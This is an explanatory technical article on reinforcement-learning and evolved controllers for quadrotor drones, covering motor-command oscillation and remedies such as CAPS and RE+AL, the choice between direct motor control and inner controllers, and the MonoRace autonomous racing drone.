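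The closest comparison that Scheper and colleagues cite is a robot swarm experiment by Francesca and colleagues, also from 2014. An evolved network and an automatically designed finite-state machine did about equally well in simulation, but on real robots the network did significantly worse while the state machine kept its performance. Francesca and colleagues attributed the state machine's success to its being built from ready-made modules, which left the search less freedom to fit the details of the simulator. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether readability helps.

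The DelFly tree was restricted too, with inputs that software had already reduced to a few meaningful numbers. Its output was less well chosen. Scheper and colleagues concluded that the tree should have set a target turning speed and left the ailerons to an inner controller. *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics* later examined this idea with a group of small drones.

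### Copying a trained network into rules

Another way to get a readable controller is to train a network first and then copy it into rules, a process called distillation. In the simplest version, a program records the network's commands in many situations and fits a decision tree to them. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs that ends in a command.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), which discusses drone navigation as related work, describes how small errors in a copy of a neural network add up and carry the vehicle into situations that the recorded examples do not cover. An existing method, VIPER, addresses this by collecting examples from the situations the copy reaches and using the original network's command as the correct one for each. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong choice has worse consequences.

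The second difficulty is that each end point of a decision tree holds one fixed command, whereas a network's output can vary smoothly. The DelFly flew with three rudder settings. A quadrotor's motors need much finer control, and a tree needs many more end points to closely approximate smooth control, which makes the tree harder to read.

Such trees can become very large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) copied networks with 50 inputs into trees with a maximum depth of 15, each with about 1,800 decision points. A person could trace any single decision through at most 15 of those points, but could hardly understand the whole tree the way the Delft researchers understood theirs. This matters less for the paper's main purpose, because software checks the trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*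 (2026) tries to make such trees smaller by cutting them back in steps and measuring the reward after each one, so that a designer can see how much each simplification reduces performance.

*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) argues that even a tree with only five questions is harder to understand than a short formula, because the reader has to trace every path. It reduced the network of one simulated grazing creature to a rule that amounts to moving towards the most grass if there is enough of it for the creature's age. The rule matched the network on about 99% of 512 random inputs. For a drone, mismatches that rare could still matter if they occurred in the last second before it reached the window.

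## Quadrotor networks that learned to shake their motors

The DelFly's program changed its steering about ten times a second. A quadrotor network that sets the motors directly may change its commands a thousand times a second or more, which makes a common fault possible. The network scores well in the simulator, but on the drone it raises and lowers each motor's power so quickly that the drone's body barely responds, while the motors heat up and the battery drains.

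A group at Boston University repeatedly encountered this fault while developing neural controllers for racing drones. The group's paper *Neuroflight* (Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros, 2019) explains how the fault destroys a motor. Each rapid change of speed draws extra current through the motor's windings. The current heats the wires until their insulation fails and they short-circuit.

The first sign had appeared in GymFC, the simulated environment in which Koch and colleagues trained their earlier networks. In one test, the best network had 44% less error than the tuned PID controller. The PID controller's motor commands levelled off after the turn began, while the network's kept oscillating. The reward depended only on the error, so it did not penalize the oscillation.

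### Why full power scores best

Consider a drone that has to move 1 m sideways, starting and ending at rest, and can accelerate or brake at no more than 9.81 m/s². It gets there fastest by accelerating at the limit for the first half metre and braking at the limit for the second. Each half takes √(2 × 0.5 / 9.81) = 0.32 s, so the move takes 0.64 s, compared with 0.90 s at half the acceleration. If the score adds up the remaining distance over the move, the totals are 0.32 and 0.45 metre-seconds. A score based on error alone therefore favours full power in one direction followed by full power in the other.

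Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, derive the general rule from control theory. Let a be the command, between −1 and 1, and let q be the amount by which each extra unit of command would improve the rest of the score. The best command depends on what the score charges for using it:

| Charge for the command | Quantity to maximise | Best command |
|---|---|---|
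| None | qa | 1 if q is positive, −1 if q is negative |
| Its size, \|a\| | qa − \|a\| | 0 if q is between −1 and 1, otherwise full power |
| Its square, a² | qa − a² | q/2, up to the limits |

Without a penalty, the quantity is linear in a, so it is always highest at one end of a's range. The controller therefore switches between extremes, which engineers call bang-bang control. Only the squared penalty produces a graded response.

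Seyde and colleagues found the same tendency in trained networks. On several standard simulated tasks, networks that could output any command within the limits mostly output values near them, and networks restricted to the two extremes generally scored about as well. In a task where a cart swings up a pole and balances it, the score penalized large commands, and the network used extreme commands for the swing and commands near zero for the balancing.

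### Fuller's problem

The sideways move needs only one switch, from accelerating to braking. A problem that A. T. Fuller posed in the early 1960s shows that a simple score can also favour endless switching. A mass moves along a line, and a limited force u pushes it towards a target at x = 0. The task is to

minimise ∫ x² dt, where x″ = u and −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

Here x″ is the acceleration. To stop exactly at the target, a mass moving at speed v must start braking at a distance of 0.5v². The optimal control starts braking later, at about 0.445v², so the mass overshoots slightly. Braking late reduces the error while it is still large, and the overshoot adds very little to the total squared error, because the square of a small error is tiny. After the overshoot, the problem is the same on a smaller scale, so it is best to brake late again.

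The exact solution repeats this infinitely many times, and each stretch between switches lasts about 0.24 times as long as the one before. If the first lasts 1 s, the next lasts 0.24 s, the one after that 0.06 s, and the whole series about 1.32 s. This is called chattering, and it also occurs in problems other than Fuller's. Ivanov, Krastanov and Ribarska note in *On the Regularity of the Extremal Controls* that Kupka later proved chattering to be structurally stable in spaces of sufficiently high dimension, which means that small changes to such a problem do not remove it.

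A digital controller holds each command for at least one time step, so it can't switch infinitely often. Fuller's problem is therefore a limiting case rather than a model of a particular drone.

Shaking can also have causes other than the score. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a toy problem in which switching is a mistake. The network receives the gap between a number and its target and outputs a command that is added to the number, so the best command equals the gap. The networks nevertheless learned something close to an on-off response and oscillated around the target. Mysore and colleagues suspect that networks learn to oscillate early in training and that further training fails to correct it.

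During training, the algorithm adds random variation to the commands to try alternatives, and the software limits the commands to the motors' range. Koch and colleagues found that this restriction also contributed significantly to the oscillation.

### Neuroflight: paying for smoothness

Neuroflight is a version of Betaflight, an open-source control program for racing drones, with a neural network in place of the PID controller. The network has six inputs: the errors in turning speed about three axes, and the change in each error since the previous step. It has two hidden layers of 32 units and four outputs, one for each motor. To discourage oscillation, Koch and colleagues added two terms to the reward:

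reward = −(e₁² + e₂² + e₃²) + α(1 − ȳ) + β × sum over motors of max(0, D − (Δy)²)

The first term penalises the three errors. In the second, ȳ is the average motor power, so the reward rises as the power falls. This term compensates for a limitation of the simulator, which held the drone on a ball joint, so equal extra power on all four motors made no difference. The same extra power would make a free drone climb.

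The third term rewards smoothness. Δy is the change in a motor's command since the previous step, and D is the largest squared change that is still rewarded. The term applied only when the errors were small, so that it would not discourage large corrections. Networks trained with the new reward changed their commands 88% less from step to step than networks trained in the original GymFC.

The researchers also tried penalising the number of oscillations, or sudden changes in the commands' rate of change. This could produce a slow square wave, in which the commands switched less often but still had large swings because nothing penalised their size.

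Neuroflight's project page dates its first stable flight to 14 November 2018. An experienced racing pilot flew the 432-gram drone through rolls, flips and a half-loop dive in gusts of more than 30 miles per hour. The mean error was about five times as large as in simulation, partly because the simulator had no wind and partly because the simulated drone was a modified version of a different model that weighed three times as much.

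The doctoral thesis *Flight Controller Synthesis via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, 2019) treats reducing energy use and oscillation as secondary goals that the reward must balance against accuracy. Koch built a more accurate model of the drone and a new reward with five terms. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) lists these terms, which differ enormously in scale. The penalty was 100 points for swinging a motor from zero to full power in one step and a million for requesting 0.1% more than full power.

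The smoothness term also had a loophole. It penalized only the largest change among the four motors, so when one motor changed, the other three could change by as much without adding to the penalty. Neither work reports that the networks exploited this.

Only one of the dozens of networks trained this way was controllable on the real drone. Its motor commands oscillated about 330 times a second, and the motors overheated so badly that Mysore and colleagues had to cut their tests short.

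### CAPS: penalising the network itself

The Boston group then tried two remedies. One of them, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), leaves the reward alone and changes what the training algorithm maximises:

J − λT × LT − λS × LS

LT = ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖

LS = ‖π(s) − π(s̄)‖

J is the algorithm's usual estimate of how well the policy performs. π(s) is the four motor commands that the network gives for the readings s, and the double bars measure the distance between two sets of commands. s′ is the readings at the next time step, and s̄ is readings chosen at random close to s. The two λs set the strength of the penalties.

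LT, the temporal penalty, is large when the commands change a lot from one step to the next. LS, the spatial penalty, is large when nearly identical readings produce very different commands. This matters because real sensors are noisy. Suppose a network raises a motor's command by 0.1 for every degree per second of error. Sensor noise of 2 degrees per second would then move the command by 0.2, a fifth of its range, even if the drone were steady. The spatial penalty favours a smaller increase for the same error.

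A reward can also include a smoothness term, as Neuroflight's did, but the algorithm then has to infer from many trials which commands led to better rewards. LT and LS depend only on the network and the readings, so the algorithm can calculate directly how each weight affects them.

Mysore and colleagues also needed a way to measure smoothness. They split the command signal into its component frequencies and calculated

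Sm = (2 / (n × fs)) × sum of Mi × fi

where Mi is the size of the component at frequency fi, n is the number of components and fs is the sampling rate. A swing at 300 cycles per second counts ten times as much as an equally large swing at 30, so a higher score means rougher commands. With a reward for accuracy alone, the score in simulation was 0.376 without CAPS and 0.002 with it, at a similar level of accuracy. Before real flights, the researchers added a reward for minimum thrust, since the simulated drone on its joint never had to hold itself up. All ten networks they trained could fly.

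### RE+AL: a reward that multiplies

The other remedy, RE+AL (Reinforcement-based transferable Agents through Learning), appeared in the 2020 paper and keeps smoothness in the reward. Mysore and colleagues blamed Neuroflight's poor results on adding terms that conflict and differ in scale, because a large gain on one can hide a failure on another. They scored three qualities from 0 to 1: accuracy, smoothness, and closeness of each motor's power to 34%, the average needed to hover. The reward is the cube root of the product of the three scores. A network that scores 1, 1 and 0.01 has a mean score of 0.67 but a reward of about 0.22.

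Neuroflight's reward had penalised changes from the previous motor command, but the network's six inputs did not include that command. RE+AL added it, along with the drone's turning speeds and their latest changes. Its training targets varied continuously, as a pilot's commands do, instead of jumping to a value and staying there.

Training took under 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours, and every network could fly. The researchers stopped training at about a million steps, although scores in the simulator were still improving slightly. In preliminary tests, networks trained for longer gave noisier motor commands on the real drone, probably because they had adapted too closely to the simulator. With some networks, however, a large yaw command (to turn left or right on the spot) sometimes made the drone jerk suddenly in roll or pitch, which the pilot could quickly correct.

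### Comparing the flights

The group flew all these controllers and a tuned PID controller on the same type of drone. The table gives averages, with roughness measured by the Sm score in thousandths.

| Controller | Error in flight | Current in flight | Roughness in simulation | Roughness in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01°/s | 8.07 A | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Best Neuroflight network | 5.19°/s | 22.87 A | 3.23 | 4.3 |
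| CAPS | 9.28°/s | 4.86 A | 0.021 | 0.16 |
| CAPS, temporal penalty only | 7.82°/s | 7.59 A | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| CAPS, spatial penalty only | 14.85°/s | 4.59 A | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| RE+AL | 4.20°/s | 5.86 A | not given | not given |

CAPS is best known for cutting power use by almost 80% compared with Neuroflight, reducing current from 22.87 to 4.86 amps. It used 40% less current than the PID controller, but its error was 85% larger. Mysore and colleagues considered an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight, though a racing pilot might disagree. Using the spatial penalty alone saved slightly more current, but the error was nearly three times the PID controller's.

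RE+AL had lower average error and drew less current on average than the PID controller. Its designers believed it was the first controller trained in simulation to outperform a well-tuned PID controller on a real task that ordinary control methods can solve. The evidence for this is thin, because the current varied by ±3.10 A, more than the 2.21 A gap between the averages, and the error also varied by more than the gap between its averages. The researchers tuned the PID controller with the standard Ziegler-Nichols method. In the *Neuroflight* experiments, Koch and colleagues had used the same method and then adjusted the result by hand to reduce overshoot, so further tuning might have narrowed the gap here. But RE+AL shows that a network can avoid violent motor commands without losing accuracy, since Neuroflight used almost four times as much current and followed the pilot's commands no better.

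The roughness scores also help to show where the shaking came from. The 2020 paper describes Neuroflight's commands as smooth in simulation and attributes the shaking to the reality gap. In the 2021 measurements, however, the best Neuroflight network was already eleven times as rough as the PID controller in simulation, and its roughness increased by only a third in flight. Checking the simulated motor commands as well as the tracking error could have revealed most of the problem before take-off. The network with only the temporal penalty is a clearer case of the reality gap. Its commands were smoother than the PID controller's in simulation but became about twenty times as rough on the drone.

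### An ordinary tuning problem?

Control engineers may find this behaviour familiar. A PID controller with its gains set too high also overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and its derivative term amplifies sensor noise. Koch and colleagues write that a reward based only on error produces something like "an over-tuned PID controller". Engineers fix a PID controller by turning down its gains, and network designers use a similar remedy when they penalise steep responses and large changes.

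This reply is right about the nature of the fault. The oscillation follows from a reward that ignores motor wear, a search that converges to on-off commands, and a network whose output changes sharply enough with its input to amplify noise. An engineer who knew the reward could have predicted the oscillation, though its size may have been a surprise.

This shaking is harder to find and fix in a network than in a PID controller. Koch and colleagues tuned the nine gains of their PID controller for Neuroflight in about half an hour. The network had 1,344 weights and no single gain to turn down, and a network that gives smooth commands in a hover may not do so in a dive. A PID controller with the same gains also behaves the same way every time, whereas repeating the same training produced dozens of networks, only one of which could be flown.

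Filtering is another standard fix, but it works less well here. A filter smooths a controller's output before it reaches the motors, but also delays it. On the toy problem, Mysore and colleagues added several filters to a trained network's output. Some caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control. The network had been trained with an immediate response, so it overcompensated for the delay. Training a network with the filter in place worked on some simple tasks, provided the network also received earlier readings, but the researchers could not make it work on the drone.

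### Smoothing methods in 2026

Newer methods try to make control smoother with less loss of performance. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) drop the spatial penalty and keep only a temporal one. They raise its weight steadily from zero during training, so the network learns to do the task first and then to do it smoothly. Their method, CATS, cut roughness by 63% on average across five simulated tasks and two training algorithms, while preserving performance.

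In one test, a simulated four-legged robot scored higher when the penalty increased gradually (4,251) than when it applied in full from the start (2,572) or not at all (3,656).

Ahn and colleagues also prove that the temporal penalty has a spatial effect. If two situations can lead to the same next situation, and the command in each must be close to the command in the next, then the two commands must also be close to each other. In the proof, the average squared difference between two such commands is at most twice the average squared change from one step to the next. It is not yet known whether this is enough for a drone. The method worked on a real robot arm, but in the CAPS flights the temporal penalty alone left the commands much rougher than both penalties together did.

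ASAP, the method in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), instead penalises changes in how fast the commands change. Successive commands of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 incur no penalty because they rise steadily, but 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 are penalised. The network can therefore make a large correction as long as it does not keep reversing it.

Researchers still disagree about why some of these methods work. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) suggests that some earlier methods got good results by smoothing the algorithm's estimate of future reward rather than smoothing the policy directly.

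Many drone researchers still put the penalty in the reward. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) trains a network to set motor speeds, with a penalty on the squared change between successive commands, which its designers compare to a damping term. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises acceleration and jerk because jerky movements may be optimal in an idealised simulator but strain real rotors, the same problem that troubled the Boston group.

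Filters are also still in use. In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), a simulation study, software smooths the network's output and limits how fast it can change. The network only adds corrections to a conventional controller, which can fly the drone without them. Delaying the corrections is therefore probably less dangerous than delaying the output of a network that does all the stabilising.

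Some designers accept a loss of precision. For policies meant for a real drone, *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) increases the penalty on changes in the commands and relaxes the rewards for exact position and speed, so the network gains less reward from correcting small errors. Its designers found this important for reliable flight outside the simulator.

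## Where to connect the network: motor commands or flight commands

The Boston group's networks set each motor's power directly, so any rough command went straight to the motors. Many designers instead have the network command a flight quantity, such as a turning speed, and let a conventional inner controller run the motors. In most experiments that compare these options, networks with direct control of the motors failed more often once conditions differed from the training simulator. An inner controller makes such failures less likely, but it can't correct a training score that rewards the wrong behaviour.

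### What an inner controller absorbs

A designer can connect a network at almost any level of an autopilot's stack of formulas. The table lists the three outputs that researchers compare most often. Body rates are the drone's turning speeds around its three axes.

| Network's output | What the inner controllers set | What they must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Lean, turning speeds and motor power | Velocity, orientation and turning speeds |
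| Total thrust and body rates | Motor power | Turning speeds |
| Single motors | Nothing | Nothing |

A 0.768 kg drone needs 1.88 newtons of thrust from each motor to hover. If one motor, mounted 0.1 m to the side of the drone's centre, is 5% weaker than in the simulator, the missing 0.094 newtons makes the drone roll. With a typical moment of inertia for this size (0.0025 kg m²), it would lean by 27° after half a second if nothing corrected it.

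To stop an unwanted roll, a network that commands body rates can keep commanding a turning speed of zero. The inner controller measures the roll with a gyroscope and adjusts the motors until the roll stops, whatever caused it. A network that sets the motors directly also receives gyroscope readings in most designs, but it has to make the correction itself, and training tuned its corrections to the simulated motors.

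A body-rate controller usually does not correct errors in total thrust. If all four motors are weak, the drone sinks without turning, and the network has to detect the descent and command more thrust. A velocity controller would correct the descent too.

### Three outputs compared

In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) trained networks that had the same inputs and structure and differed only in their output. Each network learned to follow more than 600 flight paths over 50 million simulated steps. The researchers then measured the drone's average distance from the path in two kinds of test.

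The matched test used the same simulator as training. The mismatched test used a more accurate model of aerodynamic forces and delayed every command by 20 milliseconds. For this test, the researchers trained the networks with domain randomisation, varying mass and inertia by up to 30%. The table gives average errors in centimetres for ten networks of each type. "Crash" means that at least one of the ten crashed.

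| Flight path | Test | Single motors | Thrust and body rates | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | Matched | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| Hover | Mismatched | 11.3 | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Random path, up to 8.9 m/s | Matched | 3.0 | 2.0 | 85.7 |
| Random path, up to 8.9 m/s | Mismatched | 17.6 | 2.6 | 78.9 |
| Race track, up to 14.2 m/s | Matched | 9.2 | 12.3 | 197.9 |
| Race track, up to 14.2 m/s | Mismatched | Crash | 14.9 | 176.7 |

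Single-motor networks did well when the simulator was accurate. With the mismatch, they crashed on all four of the fastest paths, while the body-rate networks hardly got worse. The mismatch also had little effect on the velocity networks, but they were too inaccurate for racing because a velocity command doesn't account for how quickly the drone can change its motion.

The researchers ran the same tests on model predictive control, a conventional method that uses a model of the drone to plan the next moments of flight and replans at every step. It crashed on two of the racing paths when it set the motors directly, and on none when it commanded body rates. The weakness therefore comes partly from controlling the motors directly, with or without a neural network.

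Two things probably put the single-motor networks at a disadvantage in this test. Their training varied mass, inertia, gravity and drag, but not the delay, so they first flew with a delay in the test itself. They also issued only 50 commands a second, far fewer than the motor network of Hegre and colleagues. An inner controller can make many small corrections between a slow network's commands.

On the real drone, communication added a 60-millisecond delay, and Kaufmann and colleagues did not fly the single-motor networks. The body-rate networks flew at over 45 km/h, with an average error of 4 cm in hover and 53 cm on a race track. The velocity networks' error on the same track was about 2 m.

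### How thrust and body rates became the usual choice

Later projects often adopted thrust and body rates because of this benchmark. In *The Power of Input*, Dionigi, Costante and Loianno (2024) kept that output fixed and varied the inputs. All eight networks received the position error and their own previous commands. Some also received the drone's orientation, its turning speeds or both. Half received the position error relative to the room and half relative to the drone. The researchers varied the drone's mass, inertia and drag by up to 10% in training, delayed commands by up to 10 milliseconds, and flew the networks on a real quadrotor without further training.

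The network with the room-based error and all the other inputs hovered with an average error of about 5 cm along each axis. Networks that received only relative position and their own commands could do about as well as networks with more inputs. This is probably because the inner controller has its own gyroscope and carries out the turns the network commands, so the network can roughly infer the drone's tilt from its recent commands and the resulting motion. This would be much harder if the network controlled the motors directly.

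Dionigi and colleagues also had to deal with errors in total thrust, so they had the network command changes in thrust instead of thrust itself. This works much like the integral term of a PID controller.

All eight networks had the same output, so their success does not show that it is the best one. The same applies to *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its simulator offers four kinds of output, but the researchers mainly used thrust and body rates, citing earlier studies, and flew the resulting networks on two types of real quadrotor. This output has therefore been compared with others less often than the number of projects using it might suggest.

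### Direct and indirect control on the same drone

*Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors* (Gronauer, Kissel and colleagues, 2022) reports real flights, which the Zurich benchmark lacked. The networks ran onboard a Crazyflie, a 28-gram research quadrotor, so there was no radio delay. The drone had to fly a circle half a metre across for 20 seconds.

The team compared networks that commanded the motors, the body rates or the attitude. They trained each type with three values for the motors' response time (40, 80 and 120 milliseconds) and three for the delay in the whole system (0, 15 and 20 milliseconds). They trained three networks per combination and flew each one three times, for a total of 243 flights. An hour of flight data from a conventional controller had suggested that the true values were about 90 to 100 milliseconds for the motors and 18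 for the delay.

Motor networks flew well when the simulated values were close to these or the simulated motors were somewhat slower. They often failed with other values, and they did worst of the three types when trained without a simulated delay. Body-rate networks tolerated the widest range of values. They were the only ones that could stabilise the drone after training without a delay, although most of those flights ended early because the drone strayed from the circle.

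Attitude networks did worst overall, even though they left the most work to inner controllers. Gronauer and colleagues attribute this to the attitude networks' low command rate. The motor networks received readings 100 times a second, the body-rate networks 50 times and the attitude networks 25 times, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the type of command. It still shows that adding layers of inner control does not guarantee reliable flight.

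Body-rate networks also needed a suitable limit on the turning rates they could command. They failed with a limit of 360 degrees per second and worked with a limit of 60. A designer can set this limit with one number. Limiting the power of each motor would not have the same effect, because even a small but lasting difference in power between motors makes a drone turn faster and faster.

### Three drones in a triangle

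Evolved networks showed the largest difference between levels in a real test. In *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper and de Croon had three 420-gram quadrotors form a triangle with sides of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 m. All three drones ran the same network, and none had an assigned corner. Each drone's network received the sum of the other two drones' relative positions and the sum of their distances.

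One version commanded a velocity of up to 0.5 m/s. The other changed the speeds of pairs of rotors to make the drone roll or pitch, and also received the drone's turning speeds, tilt and velocity as inputs. A conventional controller held the height in both versions, so even the rotor version did not fully control the motors.

| | Rotor version | Velocity version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated time step | 0.01 s | 0.2 s |
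| Computing time | 18 hours | 30 minutes |
| Success in simulation | 79% | 84% |
| Success if collisions are ignored | 90% | 98% |
| Real drones | Lost stability | Formed the triangle |

The two versions differed little in simulation. On the real drones, the rotor version quickly lost stability when it took over from hover and exceeded the 20° safety limit on lean. The researchers could not readily find the cause because the network had many inputs and the motion was fast. The velocity version formed the triangle with an average error of 3.4 cm in the reported flight.

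The simulator was wrong for the velocity version too, because it didn't model how real drones overshot their commanded velocities and disturbed each other with the air from their rotors. Scheper and de Croon then tested the network in simulation with a range of slower and more oscillating velocity responses. It still succeeded in at least 85% of runs in every case except the slowest and most oscillating one, where it always failed. An inner controller therefore doesn't have to behave exactly as simulated, but it can't differ too much.

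Each version also always formed its triangle facing the same way, though nobody had requested this and the score measured only the lengths of the sides. When the researchers repeated the evolution, the orientation was different but again fixed. A fixed orientation gave each drone a simple set of readings to aim for. To test the effect, the researchers held two drones in an orientation the network did not use. The network's commands would have brought the third to rest at one of three places, none of which completed the triangle.

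An inner controller could not have prevented this inflexibility, which came from the score rather than from errors in the simulated motors.

### Getting up from the ground

Inner controllers vary in quality. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a network to lift a fallen drone into a stable hover. The drone's propellers could reverse, so it could push itself off the ground whether it was upright or upside down. Its only sensors were motion sensors, a distance sensor and an optical-flow sensor, which measures how quickly the ground moves past. It had no navigation camera or state estimator.

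The team compared two inner controllers for the network's body-rate commands. The simpler one has only a proportional term, which sets a turning acceleration:

desired acceleration = K × (commanded turning speed − measured turning speed)

Like the height rule with a weak battery, it leaves a lasting error under a steady disturbance, such as an off-centre load. The other controller, incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), adds a second step:

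new torque = torque from the motors now + G × (desired acceleration − measured acceleration)

Torque is a twisting force, and G is a constant. INDI estimates the present torque from the motors' measured speeds. If the drone's angular acceleration differs from the desired value, INDI changes the torque to make up the difference. It can do this without identifying the cause, which may be wind, a load or a wrong figure for the drone's inertia.

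In 5,000 simulated recoveries per design, the network succeeded 95% of the time with INDI, 89% with the proportional controller and 69% when it set the motor speeds itself. All versions had the same amount of training, and a network that has to learn motor control as well might have caught up with more. Zhao and colleagues flew only the two body-rate versions on the real drone:

| Condition | INDI | Proportional |
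|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wind | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Added weight | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Ten trials per condition are too few to establish the smaller differences. The result with added weight fits the explanation best, because a load changes the drone in a lasting way that INDI can measure and correct. INDI also reduced drift. In successful recoveries without a disturbance, the drone strayed 0.5 m on average with INDI and 1.1 m with the proportional version.

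The inner control software also reduces the risk of motors overheating from frequent reversals by letting them reverse only when the total thrust changes direction. A motor that would otherwise need to push against the total thrust idles instead. This rule reduces the drone's turning power, but a network that set each motor freely would have to learn from the score to limit reversals.

### Flying well without an inner controller

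Direct motor control can also work on real drones. In *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real*, Molchanov, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained networks in simulation to set motor outputs directly and transferred them to several different quadrotors, though the flights stayed close to hover.

Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) give a more demanding example in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, using a newer and more powerful Crazyflie of about 40 grams. They measured how its motors responded in flight and how much thrust they produced on a test stand, and estimated the drone's inertia by matching simulated flights to real ones. They then trained motor networks in the resulting simulator. One flew the drone between points 6 m apart in two seconds, and another helped it perform a double backflip with only 1.8 m of vertical movement.

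The team also tested how much domain randomisation the hovering network needed. The full amount varied mass by 10%; inertia, motor response and thrust by 20%; and the centre of gravity by 1 cm. The team trained other networks with none, half or one and a half times that amount. The table compares the networks in real flight with two conventional controllers supplied with the drone and left at their standard settings.

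| Controller | Mean distance from target | Variation in motor commands |
|---|---|---|
| Network, no randomisation | 285 mm | 0.020 |
| Network, half | 100 mm | 0.025 |
| Network, full | 43 mm | 0.020 |
| Network, one and a half times | 71 mm | 0.055 |
| PID | 28 mm | 0.023 |
| Mellinger controller | 55 mm | 0.039 |

Even without randomisation, the drone flew level and steadily. Its error was mainly in height, which Gräfe and colleagues attribute to small errors in the simulated mass and thrust. A body-rate controller would not have corrected this, since it leaves total thrust to the network. Such a controller does prevent unwanted rotation, but the network's own ability to do this transferred without randomisation because the simulator was accurate enough.

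Too much variation made the network less precise, because it had to cope with drones very unlike the real one. In the Zurich benchmark, too, randomisation slowed the single-motor networks' training and left them with a much lower final score. Using wider randomisation instead of measuring the drone can therefore make the network perform worse.

In *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics*, Shen and Chan (2026) report difficulty even during training in simulation. Their network commanded total thrust and torques, which a fixed formula converted into motor speeds with no measurement of the result. The simulated motors took 76 milliseconds to make 63% of a change in speed. Networks learned to control height, and then height and pitch together, but none achieved stable flight in full three dimensions. They concluded that realistic motors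 make learning harder.

However, Shen and Chan compared four training algorithms with the same slow motors, so their results do not isolate the effect of the motors. Motor lag can also be overcome. Both Crazyflie teams trained motor networks with similar lags and flew them, using PPO, the algorithm that made no progress in Shen and Chan's simplest task.

### When the inner controller gets in the way

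The case for direct motor control is strongest near the motors' limits. Suppose each motor's power runs from 0 to 1. A network commands thrust that requires an average of 0.95, and a roll that requires 0.1 more on the left and 0.1 less on the right. The left motors would need 1.05, which is above their limit. If the inner controller caps them at 1, the average falls to 0.925 and the difference between the sides shrinks from 0.2 to 0.15. If it instead lowers all four power settings by 0.05, the drone makes the full roll but the average falls to 0.9.

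These rules make the drone fly differently, and a network trained with one may turn too little or sink when flown with the other. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by using the same inner controller in simulation and on the drone. A network that sets the motors directly can learn how best to divide the available power. The matched tests in Zurich suggest a modest benefit. Networks that commanded each motor had about half the error of those that commanded body rates on one of the fastest paths, and model predictive control was more accurate on every path when it set the motors directly.

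An inner controller can also add delay, because it reacts to a difference between the commanded and measured motion. In the triangle simulations, a rotor took about 0.03 seconds to make 63% of a commanded change in speed, while a drone took about 0.36 seconds to make 63% of a commanded change in velocity. Much of the 0.36 seconds went into leaning and accelerating the drone, which also takes time when a network sets the rotors directly, so the inner controller adds less delay than the difference between the two figures suggests.

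An inner controller is therefore safer when the drone carries changing loads, flies in wind, or receives its commands late or infrequently. It also suits designers who have only a rough model of the motors. Direct motor control becomes attractive when the network runs quickly on board, the designers have measured that particular drone's motors and delays, and the task requires nearly all the available power. Racing fits this description, and the strongest example of direct motor control is the racing drone MonoRace.

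## A racing drone whose network drives the motors directly

In April 2025 a drone called MonoRace beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. A neural network with about 10,000 adjustable numbers set the power of its motors 500 times a second, with no inner controller. The drone came from a lab at Delft University of Technology whose members include Guido de Croon, who also worked on the DelFly's behaviour tree. The paper *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the win and the drone's failures. In the most serious failure, violent manoeuvres overloaded one of the drone's sensors, and the drone then lost track of its position and crashed.

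### From Zurich to Abu Dhabi

An autonomous drone had beaten champion pilots once before, in 2022, when Swift, a system from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three of them. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) attributes four of Swift's ten losses to collisions with the opponent, four to hitting a gate and two to slower flying. Swift's network commanded thrust and body rates. Its designers controlled the hall, so before racing they could record about 50 seconds of flight with a motion-capture system, which measures a drone's exact position from outside the drone. They could then use the recording to correct their simulator.

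In Abu Dhabi the organisers supplied the drones, built the track and did not allow motion capture. Each race was two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 m wide. MonoRace won its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59. The official results list no finishing time for its human opponent in either heat, and none for either drone in the final. MonoRace therefore won the title partly because its opponents did not finish, but it was also faster than the humans, whose best time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds.

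Bahnam and colleagues date the race to 11 and 12 April, but some accounts misdate it. Popular Science places it in November 2025, and TU Delft's announcement gives "Saturday, April 14", although the Saturday was the 12th. The article by Bahnam and colleagues appeared in *Science Robotics* on 14 October 2026, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*.

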